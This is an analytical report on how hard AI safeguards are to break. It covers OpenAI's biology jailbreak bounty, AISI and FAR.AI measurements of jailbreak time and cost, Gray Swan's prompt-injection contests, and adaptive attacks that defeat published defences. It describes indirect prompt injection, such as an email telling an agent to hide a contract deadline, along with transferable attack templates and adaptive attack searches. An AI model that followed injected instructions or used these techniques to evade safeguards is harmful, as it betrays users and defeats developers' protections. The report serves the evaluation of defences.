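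The number of participants alone would make a large difference to what can be concluded from the bounty. If nobody won and each expert's campaign counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next comparable expert succeeds is about 45% with five campaigns and about 6% with fifty. OpenAI presumably knows how many experts took part, and its staff can draw conclusions from the bounty that nobody else can.

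The rule changes are only weak evidence of whether anyone won the reward. OpenAI may have doubled the GPT-5.5 reward so late in the round because nobody had yet claimed it. But the announcement no longer reserved the money for the first winner, so OpenAI could also have already paid one person and wanted to find more jailbreaks. If nobody had won, OpenAI would have a reason to advertise that, and it has not, but it may keep all results from this programme confidential.

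Outsiders may not know which model the participants are attacking. OpenAI names only GPT-5.6 as in scope and promises to tell participants about later changes. It has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external testing. Readers can't tell from the public announcement whether the biology bounty contributed to that finding.

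### What an unclaimed prize would show

Suppose OpenAI did announce that nobody had won. The value of that news would depend on how hard people had tried. Someone who takes part for the money will search only if

chance of winning × reward > hours of work × value of an hour

If a researcher thinks they have a 10% chance of winning and values their time at $100 an hour, a $25,000 reward justifies 0.1 × 25,000 / 100 = 25 hours of work, and a $50,000 reward justifies 50. If they think the chance is 2%, the $50,000 reward justifies only 10 hours.

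Paying only the first person to succeed justifies less work, because participants compete for the same prize. Suppose there are twenty equally skilled participants and a 50% chance that one of them succeeds. Each has a 2.5% chance of winning $25,000, which at $100 an hour justifies about six hours of work, or 125 hours across the group. Adding participants would not raise the total, because each would have a smaller chance of winning. Even if success were certain, the prize would justify only 250 hours in total.

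Anthropic's first private round cost it only about $20 per hour of testing, so $100 may be more than many participants require. Some take part out of curiosity or to build a reputation. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement weakens the reputational motive, because researchers can't publish successful attacks. Skilled researchers can also earn money elsewhere. OpenAI's public bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, more than three times the biology reward (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

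The uncertainty about effort weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose strong safeguards would survive a serious search 95% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. If outsiders knew that a serious search had taken place, an unclaimed prize would cut the odds that the safeguards were weak by a factor of about 3.2. If they thought it equally likely that nobody had searched seriously, the factor would be only 1.5. (These probabilities are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.)

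The size of the reward also limits what even a serious search can show. A researcher who expected a jailbreak to take 600 hours, or $60,000 of work, would have no financial reason to look for one for a $50,000 reward. The prize could therefore go unclaimed even if breaking the safeguards cost only slightly more than the reward. Someone trying to build a biological weapon might spend far more.

### The case for secrecy

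Anyone can copy a universal jailbreak, so publishing one before it is fixed would give attackers a working tool. Publishing it afterwards is safer but still carries some risk, because a slightly altered version might get past the fix or another company's safeguards.

The questions are also sensitive because a list of the requests OpenAI most wants to block would give attackers some idea of which steps matter. OpenAI likewise publishes only a summary of its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards, leaving out information useful to attackers. It also withholds its scenarios for novel biological threats, though it has shared them with selected outside experts.

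Vetting helps because a successful attack produces an answer that may be hazardous, and somebody has to read it to judge whether it is correct. A biosecurity specialist is better equipped to do this than an anonymous entrant, and more likely to handle the text responsibly. An open contest would also let malicious users practise among the legitimate testers. Anthropic accepted that risk in its public demonstration and got far more participants as a result.

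These are good reasons to keep prompts, questions and answers confidential, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of participants or whether anyone won.

### The case against it

OpenAI writes the questions, selects the participants, grades their attempts and decides how much a partial success is worth. Nobody outside the company can check these decisions. A participant who thinks OpenAI graded a finding too harshly, or failed to fix it, can't say so publicly, because the agreement covers communications as well as methods. The announcements give no date or event after which participants may speak.

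Another weakness is that the bounty covered only Codex Desktop, although anyone planning to misuse GPT-5.5 could also have used ChatGPT or the API. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 system card that its thresholds for acting against accounts vary between products, so an attack's failure in Codex Desktop is limited evidence that it would fail in the others.

The winning rule also excludes attacks that could matter in practice. A real attacker can use a different prompt for each question, build up to a request over a long conversation, and try again after a refusal. In the first two rounds, a team that used a different prompt for each question could still win $10,000. Since the GPT-5.5 round, such a team can receive only a discretionary award.

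The test is even harder because a prompt must succeed on every question. If results are independent, a prompt that works on any given question 80% of the time would clear all ten questions in about 11% of attempts, and all five in about 33%. Most attempts with this prompt would fail the original ten-question test, even though it would give an attacker eight answers out of ten on average. OpenAI made this requirement easier to meet when it halved the number of questions.

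OpenAI's account of the threat supports some of these conditions. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it argues that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would be an obstacle. On that view, a prompt that triggers the monitoring is much less useful to an attacker than one that doesn't, so it is reasonable to reward only prompts that avoid detection. The rule also reflects how the safeguards work together. Before the release of GPT-5.5, expert red-teamers got the model itself to fail in sustained attacks, but OpenAI says the complete set of safeguards blocked all the serious biological jailbreaks it had verified.

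However, the same argument counts against the single-prompt rule. If misuse requires repeated, tailored help, then a patient attacker with several narrower jailbreaks could also be dangerous. The bounty is best suited to finding a method that many people could copy at once, and it provides much less evidence about a skilled attacker working alone.

### What OpenAI could publish safely

OpenAI could publish a useful summary of each round without including any prompts, questions or answers. It could state the model version and product, the number of active participants, their estimated hours and their total attempts. It could also report how many people won full or partial awards, the most questions any one prompt got the model to answer, how often monitoring flagged the attackers, how long each fix took and whether the attack failed on a retest. Totals would be safer than results for individual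 questions, from which attackers could learn which topics had the weakest protection.

Disclosing a successful attack, even without details, carries a risk because others would learn that a search might succeed. OpenAI could wait to publish until it had fixed the flaw. The disclosure would also reveal little new, because OpenAI already writes in the GPT-5.6 system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It says there that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find, and a summary of the hours spent and attempts made would help readers judge whether it has succeeded.

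OpenAI already publishes this kind of information about other tests. For GPT-5.6, it ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. The best jailbreak it found initially let the model complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but none after further fixes. OpenAI also discloses that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. It doesn't explain how the attacks worked in either case.

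Biology calls for more caution than most subjects, but outside testers do publish results in this field. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release with the biological content filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* announces a full technical report with all of SecureBio's benchmark scores and a description of its methods. The comparison with OpenAI's bounty isn't exact, because SecureBio measured what the model could do, not how to get past its safeguards.

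Readers of a bounty summary would still have to trust OpenAI's figures. OpenAI could reduce this reliance on trust by letting an outside body check the figures against the programme's logs and say publicly whether they match. The AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate, since OpenAI has already given it confidential access to the safeguards.

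## Independent tests that measure the cost of breaking safeguards

Developers run bounties on their own systems and choose what to publish about them. Two outside testers publish figures on how much effort it takes to break safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

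### How long AISI's experts need

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was its first public analysis of the trends.

AISI's staff test safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that the developer's policies forbid. They look for a universal jailbreak strong enough to get forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI then reports how long an expert took to find the jailbreak.

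The report's main comparison is between two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse. On the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI estimates that this was about 40 times the effort and expects that a novice would need far longer.

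Part of this difference arises because copying an attack is faster than inventing one. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent devising the public attack. If the newer jailbreak became public, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the developer fixed the flaw. The time needed to break a system therefore depends on what attackers already know as well as on the safeguards.

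Davies (2025), whose team at AISI carries out the tests, gives two more comparisons with approximate times in *State of Jailbreaks*, but calls time a "pretty rough metric". Each time comes from a single search, so luck could account for some of the gaps. If two systems are equally hard to break, and testers find breaks at random at a constant hourly rate, the chance that a given system takes at least r times as long as the other is 1/(1 + r).

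| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | Chance of such a gap between equally hard systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 42 | 2% |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 | 3% |
| Developer, recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 9% |

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the first two gaps, but the true ratios could be much smaller or larger than the measured ones. These numbers are weaker evidence for the gap between developers, though FAR.AI's results, which come from many more attempts, support it.

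The time also depends on who does the work and whose hours are counted. AISI's seven hours are the time a specialist needed for one successful search. They are not comparable with the 27 hours per universal jailbreak that participants in one of Anthropic's bounties reported, or with the thousands of hours spent on Anthropic's public demonstration, which include the time of everyone who failed.

### Why some safeguards last longer

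AISI has found little evidence that smarter models simply recognise harmful requests and refuse them, although Davies says people thought they might when he started in the field. In data from a public competition, scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much developers invest in building and testing defences. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer does not improve the separate monitoring model to match.

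AISI has seen the most progress in biology, where developers have invested most heavily. It credits extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. Davies says his team found and reported attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and worked with both companies to fix them. Neither his talk nor the *Trends Report* lists the fixes or gives the time needed to break the same system before and after one, so readers can't tell how much security any particular fix added.

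Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. AISI may therefore have used better methods against the newer of its two systems, in which case the 40-fold figure understates how much the safeguards improved. But for someone deciding whether to release a model, the time that today's attackers need matters more than the size of that improvement.

In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation replaces expert hours with computing time, so expert hours alone no longer measure the effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure*, a 2026 paper on this problem, proposes measuring the total number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. It argues that success rates after a fixed number of attempts hide the effort involved, because the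 computation attacks require can differ by orders of magnitude. This measure suits automated attacks well, but it does not account for a human expert's judgement.

AISI also continued to break the safeguards on new models in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. This is a useful check on FAR.AI's results for the same model.

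### FAR.AI's search

In July 2026 FAR.AI published the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four flagship models under nearly identical conditions. Its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million valid combinations, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 by choosing techniques that tend to work. All the attacks were static, meaning the software did not adjust them to the target's answers.

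The test set contains 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions that outside specialists reviewed. The other half are less technical, and their harmful purpose is obvious. Running every attack on every request for all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI eliminated weaker attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per domain under the same rule, and finally on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72.

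| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

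FAR.AI counted each attack once if it was universal in at least one domain, even if it worked in several. But it counted two attacks separately even if they shared most of their techniques. The 448 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 are therefore 448 working combinations of techniques, which probably exploit far fewer separate weaknesses.

F5, which sells security products, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its ranking when both models entered its August list (*capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026).

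### How far the rate depends on the search

The red-teamer's guided attacks were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a single "break rate" for either model makes little sense. At the same rates, 1,500 random attacks would have produced about 95 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 27 on Gemini, while 1,500 guided attacks would have produced about 1,155 and 693. FAR.AI's published totals of 448 and 249 reflect its decision to run two random attacks for every guided one.

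Even the size of the gap between the models depends on the search method. Grok yielded 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random search, but only 1.7 times as many under expert guidance.

Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the ranking by success rate was nearly the same for random and guided attacks, with a correlation of 0.93. FAR.AI concludes that the red-teamer exploited the same weak points more efficiently and did not uncover different ones. A random search is therefore a reasonable, low-effort way to decide which domains need attention first, but a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed. Even the guided attacks may understate that rate, because the red-teamer did not tailor them to any model or domain.

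### What no successes in 1,500 attacks shows

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2%, on the share of attacks that are universal. This bound applies only to this mix of random and guided attacks. For guided attacks alone, which are more like what a competent attacker would try, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. The true bounds are somewhat higher, because attacks built from the same 67 techniques tend to fail together.

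Neither bound covers attackers who adapt. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because of their cost, although it says they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AISI's success against GPT-5.6 shows how much this omission can matter, although its experts may have attacked earlier builds with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's zero is still useful evidence for OpenAI that combining widely available techniques without adapting them is unlikely to be enough.

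FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after the model returned to service with a new cyber classifier. Another limit of the result is that narrow bypasses score zero on the leaderboard, and the bypass that had led the US government to restrict the model was narrow. An attack that works on 70% of the requests in all five domains would also score zero.

Errors in the automatic grading further weaken some of the results that showed no universal jailbreaks, including the random search's results in biology on all four newer models. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology, it missed a third. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The grader probably misses borderline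 answers more often than detailed ones, since it did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI argues that the grader's errors do not affect the comparison between models, because the error rates were similar wherever it could measure them. It could compare the rate of missed successes only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because the checked answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no real successes. Still, the grader's error rate would have to differ extremely between models for it to miss hundreds of universal jailbreaks and report none.

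The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often safeguards block harmless requests. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before the model answered. FAR.AI sent no comparable set of harmless requests, so a developer could improve its ranking with safeguards that also block legitimate chemistry and security work. The classifiers in Anthropic's first bounty did block legitimate requests.

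### From jailbreaks to dollars

FAR.AI calculates its headline cost by dividing the money it spent on a model's random search by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. This implies that the search cost about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks at an average of $58) and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 at $278).

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to recognise it. FAR.AI therefore also models an attacker who tries candidates in random order, tests each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about 100. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is roughly

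price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

FAR.AI raises the result when the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because an attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

Cost estimates depend heavily on the method used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24, which is presumably an average like the headline figure. The cost rises to $206 if the attacker screens candidates first, and to $954 if the attacker fully tests every candidate. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain in the announcement, but in the other two calculations it is the most expensive of the four domains where attacks worked. The order of the models never changed when FAR.AI varied its assumptions widely, so the estimates are more reliable for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker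 would pay.

The announcement also overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The $58 is an average, and the full report counts an attack towards it if the attack is universal in at least one domain. Neither search found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is an estimated lower bound, because FAR.AI found no jailbreak whose cost it could measure. If n candidate jailbreaks all fail, the rule of three implies that an attacker should expect to try at least n/3 before finding one that works. FAR.AI converts that number of attempts into dollars, so twice as many failed attacks would double the figure even if the models stayed the same. The figure is identical for both models, so it cannot show which is harder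 to break.

The estimate applies only to someone who uses FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would first have to build or buy something similar, and the estimate doesn't include that cost. An expert who charges $200 an hour and succeeds in ten hours by another method would cost $2,000.

### What a cost figure is good for

A cost, unlike a success rate, can be compared with an attacker's budget. Nearly anyone who wants to break Grok 4.5 can afford a $58 search. A minimum cost of $14,200 would deter many individuals but few organised groups, and it is less than half the $35,000 that Anthropic offers for a single universal jailbreak. A developer that wants to keep out a well-funded group would need evidence, from tests with attackers who adapt, that the cost is much higher.

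These tests can also show whether a new version is better defended, provided the testers keep the same attacks. FAR.AI's counts allow this comparison between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, so a single overall score would have hidden the improvement in biology.

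FAR.AI plans to revise its attacks as methods advance. Scores from before and after a revision will not be comparable unless it also retests the older models. It could report results from both sets of attacks, using the old ones to measure progress and the new ones to estimate current risk.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a listed set of accessible techniques and their combinations. No known or "readily discoverable" attack of this kind should reliably produce operational help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI stresses that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but says a model that fails has weaknesses that better engineering could have prevented.

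FAR.AI recommends filters on inputs and outputs, monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activations, and training that gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's. It also advises developers to test combinations of attacks as well as single ones. Other companies have publicly described such defences and use them in their products, so it is harder for a developer to argue that this standard is unrealistic. FAR.AI suggests governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

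The standard does not define how long a tester must search before an attack no longer counts as "readily discoverable". This matters because, in FAR.AI's own tests, expert guidance raised the success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro from under 2% to almost 50%. Two honest testers with different budgets could therefore reach opposite verdicts on a model with a few rare weaknesses.

Developers might also tune their models to the listed techniques. FAR.AI removed operational details from the public report, but it gave the companies an unredacted version before publication so they could correct errors and improve their security. The report includes no replies from the companies, so readers cannot tell from it whether Google or SpaceXAI disputes the findings or has acted on them.

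*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. Results from AISI and FAR.AI are hard to compare because AISI requires answers almost as accurate as those of an unguarded model, whereas FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of the requests and does not check whether the answers are correct.

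### One weak model on the market

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so if several models are capable enough for a task, the attacker only has to pay to break the cheapest one. For chemical weapons, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker who screens candidates first would pay $102 to break Grok 4.5, $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and over $14,200 for each of the other two models. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would leave the attacker's cost at $102. If SpaceXAI fixed Grok, the cost would rise to $307. An attacker limited to these four models would have to pay over $14,200 only if Google fixed Gemini as well.

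Safeguards look better for biology among these four models, but other models are available. *Security Stress Test*, also from FAR.AI, reports that three kinds of attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy to write many of the leaderboard's harmful requests and to produce the sample answers on which it based the grading.

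Strong safeguards are still valuable when the best-defended model can do things that the others cannot. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period after defenders know of or anticipate a dangerous ability and before malicious users can easily get it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. The buffer may be short in cybersecurity. AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another recent open model performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier.

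Strong safeguards also give a developer a chance to notice attackers who try its model first, since repeated failed attacks can draw attention to an account. This does not help if the attacker starts with a weaker model. If the most capable model is itself poorly defended, attackers can use its new abilities from the day of release.

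## Open competitions against AI agents

AISI and FAR.AI mostly test what a model will tell a user who wants harmful help. Attacks on agents often harm the user instead. Agents read emails, web pages and code that strangers wrote, and they use tools that can send messages, change files or spend money. A model that never explains how to make a weapon may still follow an instruction in an email to forward a confidential file, so agents need separate tests.

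Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long sequence of text, with no hard barrier between instructions and data. An attacker who controls part of the sequence can put instructions there. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user types the malicious text, as in a jailbreak.

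Attacks on agents are often easier to grade than jailbreaks because a program can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. Grading a jailbreak requires judging whether the answer is detailed enough to be dangerous.

The best-known early contest targeted chatbots. In August 2023, about 2,200 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked models from eight developers in 50-minute sessions. The organisers, led by the convention's AI Village, wanted more people to learn how to test models, which companies had mostly done in private. Such short sessions can expose flaws, but they reveal little about how well a model resists someone who keeps trying for weeks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that red-teaming exercises in general differed widely in purpose and setting, and warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every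 risk verges on "security theater".

### Gray Swan's competition of 2025

In September 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened the Arena, an online platform where people compete for money by attacking AI models. In the first contest, the weakest chatbots withstood attacks for minutes and the strongest usually for about a day, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

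From 8 March to 6 April 2025 the company ran a much larger contest against agents, with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants attacked 22 models from eight companies without knowing which model they faced. In each of 44 scenarios, the model acted as an agent with simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records must not show one patient's data to another. In another, a pharmaceutical sales agent must not charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin. Participants won by getting the agent to leak confidential data, adopt a forbidden goal, produce prohibited content or take a forbidden action. An automated judge ruled on submissions, and participants could appeal to AISI's experts.

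Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of those (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, calculated per user session. Comparisons between contests can mislead if they mix these two kinds of rate.

Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own methods and the scenarios differed. But indirect attacks succeeded much more often in all three categories where participants used both kinds, which suggests that a developer who tests only what users type will miss much of the risk.

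Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes, or less than 10 cents per attempt and about $2.80 per success. It rewarded the number and speed of successes as well as the first break of each target. This gave participants a reason to reuse a working attack wherever it might succeed again, so the 62,000 successes are not a count of separate weaknesses.

### Attacks that carry over between models

Many attacks worked in other scenarios and on other models with little change. Zou and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in several scenarios and on several models. One such attack template made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B, from a different company, in 33%. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Attacks that worked on the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common.

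The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in close to 100% of them. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not taken part in the contest, so the attacks did not work only because of quirks in the original targets. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a stock of proven attacks, and they would be much lower for someone starting from nothing.

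Larger models did not reliably resist attacks better. Zou and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different failure rates. Letting a model reason for longer before it acted helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Across all the models, more capable ones showed some tendency to do better, but the exceptions were too large for a developer to count on the next model being safer. These results fit AISI's view that robustness depends mostly on how much a developer invests in defences.

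### Later rounds and the relaunch

Gray Swan's next big contest lasted three weeks, offered $40,000, and allowed only indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign in the agent's final reply that something had gone wrong. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

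That is a success rate of 3.2%, almost the same as in the 2025 contest. But the models were newer, the attackers could not use direct attacks, and the concealment rule made success harder, so the similar rates don't show that defences stayed the same. Comparing models within the same contest is more informative. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards these results, and Opus in 13 of them.

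Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one attempt. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Gray Swan also asked some developers to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. The results therefore reflect the models alone and probably understate the security of the finished products.

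For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so a longer contest would probably have found more.

This contest also showed more clearly how attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One participant wrote all 63 attacks that used the most widely applicable template, and they succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

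Capability was again a poor predictor of robustness across the 13 models. Within Anthropic's family, however, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The contest offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios planned every week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to do this work. Fooling a chatbot took ingenuity, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because someone has to set up the web pages, files and tools it will encounter. The new Arena has practice challenges and training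 certificates for beginners, and requires a human to supervise any AI agent in the contest.

### Gray Swan's other business

The contests supply Gray Swan with data for products it sells. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Bosnian, the company uses the attacks to train Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Most of Gray Swan's revenue comes from the leading AI companies, and OpenAI was its first customer. Zico Kolter, who founded Gray Swan with Fredrikson, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs its safety and security committee, which oversees major model releases.

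Gray Swan therefore has a commercial reason to show that models are vulnerable without extra protection, and a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it ranks. Anthropic also proposed the indirect-injection contest, and its models did best. Favouritism is less likely because participants saw only random names for the models and, in most of that contest's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Two government bodies, AISI and its American counterpart, can also check the results because Gray Swan gave them the full data.

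The company has since taken a step towards separating its public work from its customers. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model risks, which it funds itself and over which it keeps editorial control. It also has a published conflict-of-interest policy, but it enforces that policy itself, and the tracker's results can still affect sales of its defences.

### Why fixed tests overstate security

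Developers can replay attacks from a contest against each new model, which is cheap and makes comparisons easy but tests only attacks that already exist. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks, Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* measures how much better attackers do when they adapt. The developers of most of the 12 defences it tested had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used four kinds of attack. Each repeats a cycle of proposing an attack, checking how close it came to succeeding, and improving the promising versions.

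One method used a language model to propose new versions of an attack based on how the target had responded to earlier ones. When the defence was a filter, the search also used the filter's confidence score. A second method gave the attacking model the defence's published description, then trained it by rewarding progress. A third used calculations on the target's internal numbers. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 and watched the agent's actions as they refined their attacks.

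The table shows results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but its median successful run needed only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
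|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
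| Model Armor | Filter from Google | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The problem is clearest for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so the test could not distinguish a useful defence from a useless one. The adaptive search could distinguish them, since it succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, while adding PromptGuard made no difference.

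The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign trains a model to ignore injected instructions, and its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. The adaptive search raised this to 96%. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case the researchers tried. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time, and RPO, which adds a protective prompt, failed 98% of the time. Data Sentinel checks outside text by testing whether it disrupts a secret task. The attackers got past it every time and made the model do a different job with over 80% accuracy.

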